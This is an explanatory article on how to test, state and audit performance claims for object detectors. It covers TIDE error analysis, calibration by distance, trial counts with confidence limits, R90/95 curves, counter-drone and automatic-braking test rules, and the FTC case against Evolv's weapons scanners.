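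Dumitru and Spînu ran a test of this kind with 96 listed people and 4,069 unlisted ones. At their chosen threshold, the system correctly named 97.0% of 1,577 photographs of the listed people and matched none of the unlisted ones. A stricter threshold lowered the share named correctly to 83.0% and a looser one raised it to 98.8%, still without any false matches. These figures exclude photographs in which the software did not find exactly one face, which Dumitru and Spînu reported separately. The 97.0% is therefore accuracy among detected faces, and the end-to-end figure would be lower if the software missed any listed people's faces.

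The same plot works for the example camera. The vertical axis would show the share of all people whom the system both detects and labels "person", and the horizontal axis the number of false "person" reports per hour, with a separate curve for each distance. Unlike an ordinary ROC curve, this one may never reach 100%. Lowering the threshold produces more boxes, but they don't help if the network labels a distant person "deer".

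### What mean average precision combines

Most published scores for neural detectors are mean average precisions. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, set out the calculation:

1. For each class, match every real object to at most one box. The box must have the right label and overlap the object enough, usually by at least half of the total area the two cover. Every other box with that label counts as false.
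2. Pool the boxes from all the pictures and sort them by score, highest first.
3. Work down the list. After each box, calculate the precision and recall of the list so far.
4. Plot precision against recall. The area under the curve is the average precision for that class.
5. Average the result over all classes. Many benchmarks also average over ten overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%.

Suppose a test contains four people. The detector's top four "person" boxes, from highest score to lowest, contain a person, a person, a fence post and a person. The detector also finds the fourth person but labels her "deer". Precision is 100% at each of the first two people and 75% at the third, because three of the four boxes up to that point are correct. The fourth person contributes 0 because she never receives a "person" box. The average precision for "person" is therefore (100 + 100 + 75 + 0) / 4,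 or 69%.

The score would still be 69% if the detector had missed the fourth person completely, or if it had labelled her correctly, with a low confidence score, but drawn the box too far to one side. Anyone who sees only the 69% can't tell whether the detector missed her, misplaced her box or mislabelled her.

Placement errors matter more at longer distances. At 120 metres, the example camera's target is about six pixels tall. A box of the right size that is three pixels too high overlaps it by only 33%, so the detection counts as false. Close up, where the target is 60 pixels tall, the same three-pixel error leaves an overlap of 90%. A detector's score can therefore fall sharply at long range even though it still finds and names most objects correctly.

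TIDE, the method that Bolya and colleagues propose, sorts the mistakes into six types:

- the right place but the wrong label
- the right label but a poorly placed box
- both a wrong label and a poorly placed box
- a second box on an object already found
- a box on the background
- an object missed altogether

The software then corrects one type of error at a time and measures how much the score would rise. In the example with four people, correcting the "deer" label raises the average precision from 69% to 90%, and removing the box on the fence post raises it from 69% to 75%. Wrong labels therefore lower this detector's score more than false alarms do.

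The tester has to measure each correction separately against the original score. Some earlier tools kept each correction in place while making the next, which exaggerates the effect of whichever errors they correct last. If the tester relabels the "deer" first, removing the fence post then adds 10 points instead of 6. If the tester removes the fence post first, relabelling the "deer" then adds 25 points instead of 21. Bolya and colleagues found that an earlier tool had greatly overstated the importance of background errors this way.

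A simpler check is class-agnostic recall, the share of real objects that have a well-placed box with any label. It is 90% in the first matrix if all the boxes are well placed. Comparing it with the end-to-end probability at each distance shows whether the system first stops finding objects or stops labeling them correctly.

In *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?*, Wille, Fischer and Raine (2025) tried to separate detecting animals from identifying their species in pictures of the sea floor. In earlier studies, scallops had average precisions of 58% to 73%, compared with 85% to 95% for starfish. Several of those studies attributed the lower scallop scores to a shortage of scallops in the training pictures. Wille and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of four species, using the same number of examples for each, so no detector had to choose between species. Scallops still scored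 lowest. A TIDE analysis showed that the main difficulty was telling the animals from the background.

The experiment makes the shortage an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't completely remove the effect of naming. When only the scallops have labels, a starfish counts as background. If the detector reports a starfish as a scallop, it has confused two species, but TIDE records a background error. Measuring class-agnostic recall on a detector trained with all four species would avoid this problem.

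Ma and colleagues, in a 2026 revision of their study, give scores for a system that combines lidar and camera detections on public roads. These are average precisions, in per cent:

| Object | Within 30 m | Beyond 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90.2 | 63.9 |
| Truck | 71.2 | 45.2 |
| Bicycle | 81.3 | 26.5 |
| Child | 37.0 | 1.5 |

The standard version of this benchmark puts adults, children, police officers and construction workers into one "pedestrian" class. Most of them are adults, so the pedestrian score can be good even when detection of children is very poor. The standard version also leaves out some rare objects, such as pushchairs. A rival system called CCF scored 79.8% on the common classes, 9.2% on the rare ones and 47.1% on all 18.

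To find out whether the problem was naming, Ma and colleagues scored their system again with a more forgiving rule, which ignores a "child" box if it lands on an adult or another member of the pedestrian group. The score for children rose from 32.1% to 44.7%, which means many of the false "child" reports were on other pedestrians. Also ignoring "child" boxes on every other kind of object raised it only to 44.9%. The researchers describe the rule as giving partial credit for mistakes such as calling a child an adult, but under their definition a real child labelled "adult" still counts as missed. The scores therefore don't show how many children the system found but misnamed, which matters for a car that brakes for any pedestrian.

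*Differences in Detection* (2026) notes that TIDE analyses each detector alone, so two detectors with the same error totals might miss entirely different objects. Averages can also hide a single dangerous miss. To monitor a car's detector, *LFA* (2026) therefore marks a frame as a failure if any object in it lacks a matching box of the right class. Some detectors built on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, give boxes without scores. Average precision requires ranking boxes by score, so *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) compares such models by their error types instead.

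### Whether a score of 0.8 means 80%

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 80% of the boxes scored 0.8 are correct. Testers usually check this by grouping boxes with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of its boxes that are correct. The average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each group, is the expected calibration error. The result depends on whether a box with the wrong label counts as correct.

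A low overall calibration error can hide errors that depend on distance. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.8 to each of 100 nearby boxes and 100 distant ones. If 90 of the nearby boxes and 70 of the distant ones are correct, then 160 of the 200 are correct, or 80%, and the overall calibration error is zero. But the detector is underconfident about nearby objects and overconfident about distant ones.

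Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Calib3D*, found this kind of overconfidence in networks that label each point in a lidar scan as road, car, person and so on. They divided the points into ten five-metre bands by distance. Accuracy was lower in the middle and far bands, but the networks' confidence did not fall to match. A correction that lowers confidence with distance reduced this mismatch. The bands stop at 50 metres, so the result doesn't show how bad the problem becomes at the distances in the braking example.

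Such a correction can change what a system reports. If the engineers adjust the scores in the example to 0.9 for nearby boxes and 0.7 for distant ones, a threshold of 0.75 keeps only the nearby boxes. An adjustment that ignored distance would treat both groups alike. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) proposes learning a threshold that varies with distance instead.

Calibration covers only the boxes that a detector draws. Missed objects have no score, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), so a detector could miss half the people in a field and still be perfectly calibrated. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that an ordinary detector also gives no probability that an area without a box is empty. If a car's planning software treats such an area as clear, it does so without an estimate of the chance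 that something is there.

The review adds that detectors produce large numbers of boxes with scores near zero, which can dominate the average error, so checking calibration among the boxes above the operating threshold is better. Good calibration there doesn't guarantee good detection in bad weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues in which recalibration improved the match between scores and results on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

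### Whether the label stays the same

A detector that is right in 90% of frames might always label nine objects out of ten correctly and always mislabel the tenth, or it might mislabel each object in one frame out of ten. The difference matters to the example car, which brakes only after a full second of the same label. At ten frames per second, and if the mistakes are independent, an object in the second case has a 35% chance of being labeled correctly in all ten frames of a given second.

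One way to measure stability is to count how often labels change between frames. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) did this for three methods that label every pixel in drone video. Between one sampled frame and the next, 16% to 29% of pixels changed label. Some of these changes were correct, because the drone was moving and the same pixel showed a different part of the ground. In five scenes, allowing for the camera's movement reduced the share of pixels that changed label for one method only from 30% to 26%.

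For a car, it is more useful to follow each object and count how often its label changes. Designers can then smooth the labels. The traffic-sign reader built by Mishra and colleagues uses the most common of its last five labels for a sign. Once a label has appeared often enough and with enough confidence, the reader keeps it until there is strong evidence against it. This raised accuracy on video by 10.58 percentage points. Smoothing is more valuable on video than one would expect from tests on still pictures, because three existing sign readers lost 20 to 30 points of mean average precision when the researchers moved them to video.

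Smoothing takes time, though. At ten classifications per second, five of them take half a second, during which the example car travels 15 metres. Smoothing also can't correct a mistake that the network makes in nearly every frame. Voting across frames increased the number of perfectly read plates in Dumitru and Spînu's system from 22 to 27 out of 33. The other six included plates on which the software consistently confused 5 with S. The average share of wrong characters rose slightly, from 17.3% to 18.2%, so some of the remaining misreadings must have become worse.

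A stable label can also be wrong. Testers can check for both problems by measuring the distance at which the label becomes correct and then stays correct until the car arrives. The example car needs that distance to be at least 120 metres. Suppose a tester drives towards a pedestrian ten times and the label settles at 160, 155, 150, 145, 140, 135, 130, 125, 90 and 60 metres. On two of the ten approaches the car would not have stopped in time, even though the average distance is 129 metres.

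## Designing a test that can support a range claim

Ten approaches are too few to support a braking claim. In the invented drive towards a pedestrian, the label settled in time on eight approaches out of ten. A system that succeeds only half the time would do at least that well in about one test out of 18. Even ten successes out of ten would be weak evidence, because a system that succeeds 74% of the time would achieve that in about one test out of 20.

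Aircraft engineers have the same problem with cracks in engine parts. Inspectors look for the cracks without cutting the parts open, and they can miss some. The US Department of Defense's handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) describes how to measure the reliability of these inspections. Its stated aim is to find the largest crack that an inspection can miss, not the smallest it can find. For a camera, the equivalent is the shortest distance at which it still fails to report people, rather than the longest at which it once succeeded.

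### Fixing the rules

The tester first writes down what counts as a success. For the example car, it might be a box labelled "person" that is within a metre of the real pedestrian and keeps its label for a full second. The tester also fixes the score threshold, the software version and the size to which the software shrinks each frame. If any of these changes during the test, the results before and after the change describe different systems.

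These decisions go into a test plan, along with the pass mark and the circumstances that justify a retest. *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that a good plan can run to 100 pages and should allow for broken equipment, which has forced organisers to send dozens of participants home. The retest rule also helps prevent biased results, because if a tester can discard a bad morning's trials after seeing the results, most of the discarded trials will be misses.

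Testers usually sort operating conditions into bins, and even "day" and "night" need definitions. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets daylight at 2,000 lux or more and darkness at 0.2 lux or less, so a street-lit road at 10 lux is in neither bin.

Two levels of light, two kinds of clothing and two kinds of weather combine to make eight bins, and a claim about each bin needs its own set of trials. A claim about the average across bins needs fewer trials, but the average can hide a bin in which the system nearly always fails.

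A test should use ordinary equipment and people. The Department of Defense rejects a demonstration that uses only the best inspector, and recommends choosing inspectors and sensors at random. For a camera, that means testing units from the production line instead of one the engineers have tuned by hand. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists platform vibration and dead bugs on the sensor window among the conditions that unrealistic tests leave out.

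### Distances, empty scenes and a record of the truth

Test distances should run from where the system nearly always succeeds to where it nearly always fails, with most of the trials in between. A hundred successes at 20 metres show very little about where performance starts to drop. The Department of Defense finds that crack tests tend to include too many large cracks, because small ones are hard to make. Range tests could easily have the same fault, since nearby trials are quicker to set up and usually go well.

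For inspections that give only a hit or a miss, the handbook recommends at least 60 cracks and says that 120 give a much more precise result. It recommends spacing the crack sizes evenly, whereas testers in the 1980s used a logarithmic scale that put more cracks at the small end. A range test can also space its distances evenly, but some should fall between the distances in the network's training data. The tester should test the distances in random order. Otherwise, the light may fade as the distances grow, and the tester won't be able to separate the effect of light from the effect of distance.

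The handbook also calls for at least three times as many sites without a crack as with one. A range test with a person in 60 trials would therefore have at least 180 more trials with an empty field or a confuser.

CEN's *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), a European method for testing drone detectors, includes runs with no drone in the air. It also lists birds as a major source of false alarms and suggests bringing a falconer. Testers can then fly a bird when they need one, which is a more reliable way to check for these false alarms than waiting for wild birds to pass.

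Test scenes must be new to the system. Crack inspectors who recognise a specimen from last year's test know where to look, and the Department of Defense considers the result tainted. Software usually retains nothing from a test, as *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out, whereas human observers can't help learning from one. But if the software's engineers see which trials failed, adjust the network and rerun the same trials, the second score partly measures how well they fitted the network to those trials.

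Testers also have to record where everything was. CEN recommends putting the same model of satellite-navigation logger on every drone, because wind pushes drones off their planned routes. All the clocks must also agree. If a drone is flying at 20 metres per second and its logger runs one second late, the drone appears 20 metres from where it was, and a tester could mistake that for an error by the detector. The method also calls for a weather station, since manufacturers generally leave the weather during their tests out of their data sheets.

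### How many trials

Suppose a system's true detection rate for people at 120 metres is 90%. The chance that it detects 29 in a row is 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. If a tester runs 29 independent trials without a miss, then either the true rate is above 90% or the test produced a result that would occur less than once in 20 such tests. Statisticians describe this as supporting a 90% detection rate with 95% confidence. Supporting 99% with the same confidence takes 299 trials without a miss.

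A test can allow some misses if it is longer:

| Detection rate to support, at 95% confidence | Trials with no miss | Trials with one miss | Trials with two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The shortest test is cheap, but it often fails good systems. It allows no misses in 29 trials, so a system that detects 95% of people has only a 23% chance of passing. The same system has a 41% chance of passing a test that allows two misses in 61 trials. A system that detects 99% of people passes the short test 75% of the time and the longer one 98% of the time. A supplier who is confident in a product should therefore prefer the longer test.

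The tester has to choose one column before testing starts. Suppose the supplier plans 29 trials, gets a miss and extends the test to 46, then gets another and extends it to 61. These extensions raise the chance that a system that detects exactly 90% will pass from 5% to 9%. If the supplier instead starts a new 29-trial test after each failure, the same system has a 21% chance of passing within five tests. A buyer should therefore ask how many tests the supplier ran.

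All the trials used to support a figure must also come from the conditions it describes. If 20 of the 29 took place at 50 metres and nine at 120, the test supports a claim about that mix of distances. The nine trials at 120 metres support a claim of only 72% on their own.

Testing how accurately a system labels what it detects takes more trials than testing detection, because only the detections count. If the system detects only one distant person in five, the tester needs about 145 appearances to get 29 detections. Measuring the end-to-end probability that the system detects and correctly labels a person avoids the extra trials, because every appearance counts as a success or a failure.

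### What a video frame is worth

Camera frames recorded in quick succession are not independent trials, because a man in a dark coat who is hard to see in one frame is hard to see in the next. A supplier may record 3,000 frames in a few minutes and claim to have run 3,000 trials, which overstates how much it has tested.

Suppose the frames come from 100 passes, with 30 frames in each. The correlation within a pass measures how similar those frames' results are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if every frame in a pass gives the same result. The number of independent trials they are worth is:

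*n* = total frames / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of frames per pass and *ρ* is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, the denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.9, or 27.1. The 3,000 frames are therefore equivalent to about 3,000 / 27.1, or 111, independent frames, which is barely more than the number of passes, 100.

If the system detected the person in 95% of those frames, a tester who counted them as 3,000 trials would report a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, but the margin for 111 trials is about 4 points. Doubling the frame rate wouldn't narrow the margin, because 6,000 frames from the same 100 passes are still equivalent to 111 trials. Another 100 passes would raise the number of equivalent trials to 221.

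The passes may not be independent either. Suppose ten people each walk past ten times, and the correlation between one person's passes is 0.3. The same formula gives 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 27 independent trials. Even a perfect result would then fall just short of supporting 90%. The tester would learn more from 50 people who each walked past twice.

A version of this mistake in crack inspection is the idea that repeated inspections improve the probability of detection, which the Department of Defense lists as a common misconception. If an inspector missed a crack because of the way it lies in the metal, a second inspection with the same probe will probably miss it too.

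### Hours and square kilometres

For false alarms, the tester measures time instead of counting trials. If a system raises none in *T* hours, the test supports a rate below about 3/*T* per hour, at 95% confidence. The 3 is used because a system that averages three false alarms over a given period has about a 5% chance of raising none. With one false alarm, the limit rises to about 4.7/*T*, and with two, to about 6.3/*T*.

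To support a claim of at most one false alarm a month, a school would need three months without any. A carmaker claiming at most one needless emergency stop per 10,000 hours would need 30,000 hours without one, which could be 300 hours in each of 100 cars.

When the claimed limit on false alarms is higher, recording enough hours is easier than covering enough conditions. An hour and a half without a false alarm is enough to support a limit of two an hour, but it covers only part of one evening. The formula also assumes that false alarms occur at random, so if one branch causes a dozen on a windy night, the tester should count them as one event.

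Verifying a very low false alarm rate per area can require an absurdly large test. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives an example that needs an area nearly the size of Connecticut to verify 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre. A test over 3,000 square kilometres with no false alarms would also support that rate. But a system whose true rate was exactly 0.001 would average three false alarms over that area and pass only once in 20 tests. Across Connecticut's roughly 14,000 square kilometres, the same system would raise about 14 false alarms, enough to estimate its rate to within a factor of two.

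The tester would also have to know what was on the ground across the whole state. If the software reported a military vehicle outside an armoury, the tester would have to check whether a real one was on display there before counting the report as a false alarm. The chapter concludes that such a test is not feasible. A supplier who prints such a rate has probably extrapolated it from a much smaller area.

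### From crack size to range

Engineers who inspect aircraft parts summarise a test with a single crack size, *a*90/95. They start with *a*90, the size that inspectors find 90% of the time. The best estimate of *a*90 from one test is too small about half the time, so they set *a*90/95 higher, at a limit that would exceed the true *a*90 in 95% of similar tests.

The same idea works for distance, except that the limit is set below the estimate instead of above it. *R*90 is the distance at which a system succeeds 90% of the time, and *R*90/95 is the lower limit, chosen so that it would fall below the true *R*90 in 95% of similar tests.

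These invented results are for a version of the example camera with a longer lens, with ten independent trials at each distance:

| Distance | 100 m | 125 m | 150 m | 175 m | 200 m | 225 m | 250 m | 275 m | 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The tester fits a logistic curve, a common choice for hit-or-miss results:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^((*R* − *R*50)/*s*))

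*R*50 is the distance at which the success rate is 50%, and *s* describes how gradually the rate declines with distance. The best-fitting curve has an *R*50 of 200 metres and an *s* of 20.6 metres. The success rate is 90% at *R*50 − 2.2*s*, so *R*90 is 155 metres.

The Department of Defense prefers the likelihood ratio method for calculating the confidence limit from hit-or-miss data. The tester considers every curve that fits the results nearly as well as the best one and takes the shortest *R*90 among them. Here that gives an *R*90/95 of about 132 metres. The example car needs 120 metres, so this camera would pass. Doubling the number of trials, with the same success rates, would raise the limit to about 139 metres.

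On their own, the ten trials at 125 metres support a claim of only 74%. The curve supports a stronger claim because it also uses the results at the other distances, but only if performance declines smoothly with distance. The thermal detector that Safdar and colleagues trained at half-kilometre intervals shows why a tester can't assume a smooth decline in a network. A curve fitted to results at 100, 125 and 150 metres could miss a dip at 120. The tester should plot the raw results beside the curve and run a separate set of 29 trials at the distance the car depends on.

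This curve also rises to 100% at short range whatever the data, so it doesn't suit a system that misses one person in eight even up close and therefore has no *R*90.

Pooling results can also mislead. The handbook gives an example in which combining crack results from four disks produced an average curve that described none of them. A curve that combines day and night trials could produce an *R*90/95 that is far too long for night and needlessly short for day.

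The 90/95 convention is well established. The Department of Defense validated its handbook in 2018 without replacing it, and ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) covers the same kind of analysis. But a 90% probability of detection was never meant to keep an aircraft safe by itself. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* notes that US regulators allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and that a single inspection reduces the risk only by a factor of ten. Other safeguards, such as parts that can tolerate a crack, have to provide the rest of the reduction.

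A car that relies on one camera has less backup if that camera fails. If its designers required 99% success, the best estimate of the example camera's range would fall from 155 metres to 105, which is too short even before allowing for uncertainty.

### The European counter-drone method

Drone detectors had no common test until recently. Janes (2023) quoted Geert De Cubber, a robotics researcher at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, on companies that say they detect 90% or 95% of drones: "these performance claims are worthless." His project, Courageous, developed the test method that CEN published in October 2024.

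The method treats each product as a black box and scores three functions separately.

| Function | What the tester measures |
|---|---|
| Detection | Position error, nearest and farthest detection, share of detections that are real drones |
| Tracking | Share of the time a drone has a track, how often the track breaks, how long the first track takes to appear, errors in speed and position |
| Identification | Share of required alarms the system raises, share it misses, share of its alarms that are false |

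This separation is useful because a detector that notices a drone at 900 metres, loses it and finds it again at 300 metres would have a good farthest detection but a poor tracking score. Farthest detection is a weak measure of range by itself because one lucky frame can set it, which makes it more like the smallest crack an inspector has ever found than like an *R*90.

Some of the metrics have confusing names. "Probability of detection" is listed under identification and means the share of required alarms that the system raised. "False alarm rate" means the share of all alarms that were false, so it depends on how many drones the organisers fly. If a system correctly reports 50 drones and raises ten false alarms, its rate is 17%. If it correctly reports one drone and raises ten false alarms, the rate is 91%. For a prison that gets one drone a month, the number of false alarms per day would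 be more useful.

CEN then converts the measurements to scores between 0 and 1, which users can weight by their own priorities before combining. The definitions of the measures don't include confidence limits, so a buyer comparing a score of 0.8 with one of 0.7 also needs the number of independent flights used to calculate each.

The method allows trials at different sites and in different weather, which makes it practical for police forces but makes results from different trials harder to compare. The recommended procedure is to test passive systems at the same time so that they face the same conditions. Radars have to take turns because they can interfere with one another.

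BSI, the British standards body, still listed the CEN agreement as current in June 2026. Interested organisations drafted it together as a workshop agreement, and according to its title page it is not an official CEN standard. A supplier can therefore say that it followed the method, but not that it met a European standard.

### Lidar panels and pedestrian dummies

Automotive lidar makers usually quote the distance at which the scanner gets a return from a flat panel that reflects a stated share of the light, often 10%. This measures the laser and the receiver, and scanners can be compared fairly if the panel, the sunlight and the required probability of a return are the same.

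A scanner's quoted range doesn't measure whether software can find a person at that distance. Suppose a scanner has a quoted range of 200 metres and points 0.1 degrees apart in both directions. At 200 metres the points are 35 centimetres apart, so about seven land on an adult half a metre wide and 1.75 metres tall. In their roadside test, Cui and colleagues kept only frames with at least 40 points on the target. This scanner would put 40 points on the adult at about 85 metres. A range test for the complete system would need people, and objects that could be mistaken for people, on a road with the software running.

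Braking tests examine the complete system. Under the US rule, a car must warn the driver and then brake for a pedestrian dummy without touching it. Pedestrian braking must work at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. The tester doesn't need to know what label the software gave the dummy, or when. That makes the result easy to understand, but a pass is only weak evidence about range. A car travelling at 73 km/h that brakes at 9 metres per second squared stops in about 23 metres. With half a second for the brakes to respond, it could pass even if it first reacted about 33 metres from the dummy.

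eCFR specifies a dry, level or nearly level surface, no rain or fog, and no other objects within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path unless a test calls for them. These narrow conditions make the test repeatable, but they remove most of the clutter a car would meet in a city.

The rule also includes a test for needless braking, which uses a steel plate of the kind road crews lay over trenches. The car must add less than 0.25 g to the braking a driver would produce. The plate is a sensible way to test whether radar mistakes a harmless object for an obstacle, but passing is little evidence that the car won't brake for plastic bags or steam.

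According to AB Dynamics' *What does the upcoming FMVSS 127 AEB protocol mean for automotive testing?*, an article from a maker of test equipment, FMVSS 127 requires a 100% pass rate. Five successful runs out of five would support only a 55% success rate. But a car that succeeds 90% of the time would fail at least one of five runs 41% of the time, so a carmaker that wants to be sure of passing has to build a car much more reliable than the test can show.

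Night is the hardest part. The US tests take place in near-total darkness, first with the car's low beams and then with its high beams. According to AB Dynamics, some night tests by Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, allow street lighting. A good night result in one programme therefore doesn't predict the result in the other.

The US requirements are not yet in force. Carmakers petitioned against the 2024 rule and then challenged it in court, where the case has been on hold since February 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The rule applies to most cars built from September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving that date to September 2031. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, although NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department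 Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the change as settled. In the regulator's preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on how often cars brake when nothing is there.

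## Writing the claim and auditing it

A supplier can run a sound test and still describe it in a misleading way. Suppose the supplier of the example camera tests the finished system instead of relying on the calculated 375 metres. The test numbers here are invented. On dry days, 120 adults each walk once across a mown field, 100 metres from the camera. At a fixed threshold, the software reports 114 of them, labelling 96 "person" and 18 "animal". The supplier then runs the camera on the empty field for 40 hours, and the software raises six false alarms.

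"Detects 95% of people" and "84% classification accuracy" would both be accurate summaries, but a buyer could not learn from either that one adult in five crossed the field without the software ever reporting a person.

A complete claim has ten parts:

| Part of the claim | Entry for the example camera |
|---|---|
| Task level | Detection, and labelling as a person |
| Object | A walking adult, upright and in full view |
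| Alternatives | The labels "animal" and "vehicle"; a background of grass and fence posts |
| Range | 100 metres |
| End-to-end probability | 80% measured, at least 73% with 95% confidence |
| False-alarm rate | 0.15 an hour measured, at most 0.3 with 95% confidence, counting each occasion once |
| Operating conditions | Daylight above 2,000 lux, no rain or fog, camera on a fixed mast |
| Operating point | Score threshold of 0.6, chosen before the test |
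| Software version | 4.2, processing full-size frames |
| Test data | 120 people at one site, one pass each, none of them in the training images; 40 hours of empty field |

The confidence limits come from exact formulas. For detection, the tester looks for the true rate *p* at which a system would miss six or fewer of 120 people only 5% of the time:

Σ C(120, *k*) × (1 − *p*)^*k* × *p*^(120 − *k*) = 0.05, adding up the terms for *k* = 0 to 6

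Here *k* is the number of misses and C(120, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 120. The solution is 90.4%. For the end-to-end probability, the sum runs to 24, because the system missed or mislabelled 24 people, and the solution is 73.0%. For false alarms, the tester uses the Poisson distribution, which describes random events over time. A system that averaged 11.8 false alarms per 40 hours (about 0.3 an hour) would raise six or fewer in 40 hours only 5% of the time.

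The supplier can now replace "detects people at 375 metres" with this:

> At 100 metres, in dry daylight over open grass, the system reports at least 90% of walking adults, and it reports and correctly labels at least 73% of all walking adults as people. It raises at most 0.3 false alarms an hour. Each limit has 95% confidence. The data are from 120 independent passes and 40 hours of recording at one site, with software version 4.2 and a threshold of 0.6.

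The supplier can't write "up to 100 metres", because nobody walked at 60 or 80 metres in the tests. Performance at 375 metres is unknown, though the earlier estimates suggest it may be poor.

The claim also leaves out the word "recognises", because only people crossed the field, and software that labelled every moving object "person" would have scored higher than this system did. To claim that the system can tell people from animals, the supplier has to run passes with animals too. If 59 large dogs crossed the field and the software labelled none of them "person", the supplier could add that it mislabels fewer than 5% of such dogs as people.

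The full claim is too long for the front of a brochure. A short headline such as "reports nine in ten walking adults at 100 metres in daylight" is fair if the full claim is printed near it.

### Seven checks on a claim

An auditor can check such a claim in seven steps. The early steps need only the supplier's files, so the auditor may be able to reject a bad claim before anyone has to visit a field.

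The auditor starts by asking for the raw outputs, including the video, the record of who walked where, and every box, label and score, even those below the threshold. A supplier fails this step if it offers only a spreadsheet of hits and misses or a reel of successful clips, or if its files have gaps. If the recordings cover only 31 of the 40 hours, what happened in the other nine is unknown, and six false alarms support a limit of 0.38 an hour instead of 0.3.

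Next, the auditor recomputes the scores with a separate program. If the program counts 109 detections instead of 114, the detection rate that the test supports falls from 90% to 85%. The discrepancy is a smaller problem if the supplier can trace the five missing detections to a copying error than if the supplier can't explain them.

The third step is to check exclusions and matching rules. The auditor should ask how many people crossed the field, not only how many the supplier counted. If 140 people crossed, and the supplier excluded 20 misses because those people were hard to make out by eye, the actual detection rate was 81%.

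Exclusions can also lower the false-alarm rate. *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that a recogniser may skip the edges of the picture or the area above the skyline, and that software or testers may discard poor-quality frames. If the software discarded every frame during ten hours of mist, it couldn't have raised a false alarm then, so the supplier should count only 30 hours. The auditor can check the matching rule by tightening it and counting the detections again. If 30 detections no longer count when the permitted position error shrinks from three metres to one, some of them may have been boxes around a fence post beside the path.

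The auditor then sorts the passes by measured distance, because the "100 metres" in the claim may be an average or the longest distance tested. Suppose 60 people walked at about 70 metres and another 60 at 100 metres, and the system detected everyone in the first group and 54 in the second. The result at 100 metres supports a detection rate of only 81% at the claimed distance.

In the fifth step, the auditor adds confusers that the supplier hasn't seen, such as a scarecrow, a coat on a post or a large dog. The system fails if it reports many of them as people. Some buyers discover this weakness only after installation. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes a school that had agreed to help train CurvePoint's Wi-AI detector but switched it off because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

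The sixth step is to find out which threshold the installed system uses and score the test again at that setting. An installer may have raised the threshold after complaints about false alarms. Rescoring takes minutes if the raw scores are on file, but a new software version requires processing all the video again. This step can catch a claim that combines results from two settings. At a threshold of 0.4, the system might detect 114 people and raise six false alarms an hour. At 0.6, it might detect only 80 people but raise six false alarms in 40 hours. If a supplier prints "95% detection" beside "0.15 false alarms an hour", the first figure comes from the 0.4 setting and the second from the 0.6 setting, and neither setting achieves both.

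Finally, the auditor compares the claim with records from sites that use the system. If one site had 50 false alarms in 100 hours, its rate of 0.5 an hour is well above the claimed limit. Either the test was too easy or the site is outside the stated conditions, and the supplier should say which.

Site records are much less informative about misses, because usually nobody knows they happened. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a school system that identified six real firearms. That is good evidence that the system can find guns, but calculating a detection rate also requires knowing how many it missed. A buyer can partly fill this gap by having staff carry test objects past the system unannounced.

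### Evolv's weapons scanners

The American company Evolv sells a walk-through scanner called Evolv Express to schools, stadiums and hospitals. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields instead of a camera to sense the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry. The system has to tell a weapon from a laptop or a water bottle, so a claim about it needs the same parts as a claim about a camera, except range.

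In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, took Evolv to court. The FTC alleged that the company had misrepresented the scanner in several ways. According to the complaint, Evolv had claimed that it would:

- detect all weapons
- ignore harmless personal items without people having to take them out of pockets or bags
- detect weapons faster and more accurately than a metal detector
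- reduce false alarms
- cut labour costs by 70%

According to the complaint, a student carried a seven-inch knife through a scanner in October 2022 and used it to stab another student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to Gizmodo. Another scanner missed an off-duty police officer's gun, and one raised an alarm for a lunchbox.

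*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the FTC's first charge against Evolv. The scanner allegedly failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. At higher settings it detected more, but raised so many false alarms that it lost much of its advantage over a metal detector. If that is right, Evolv's claims about weapons and harmless items could not both be true at any one setting, and an audit at the deployed setting would have exposed the conflict.

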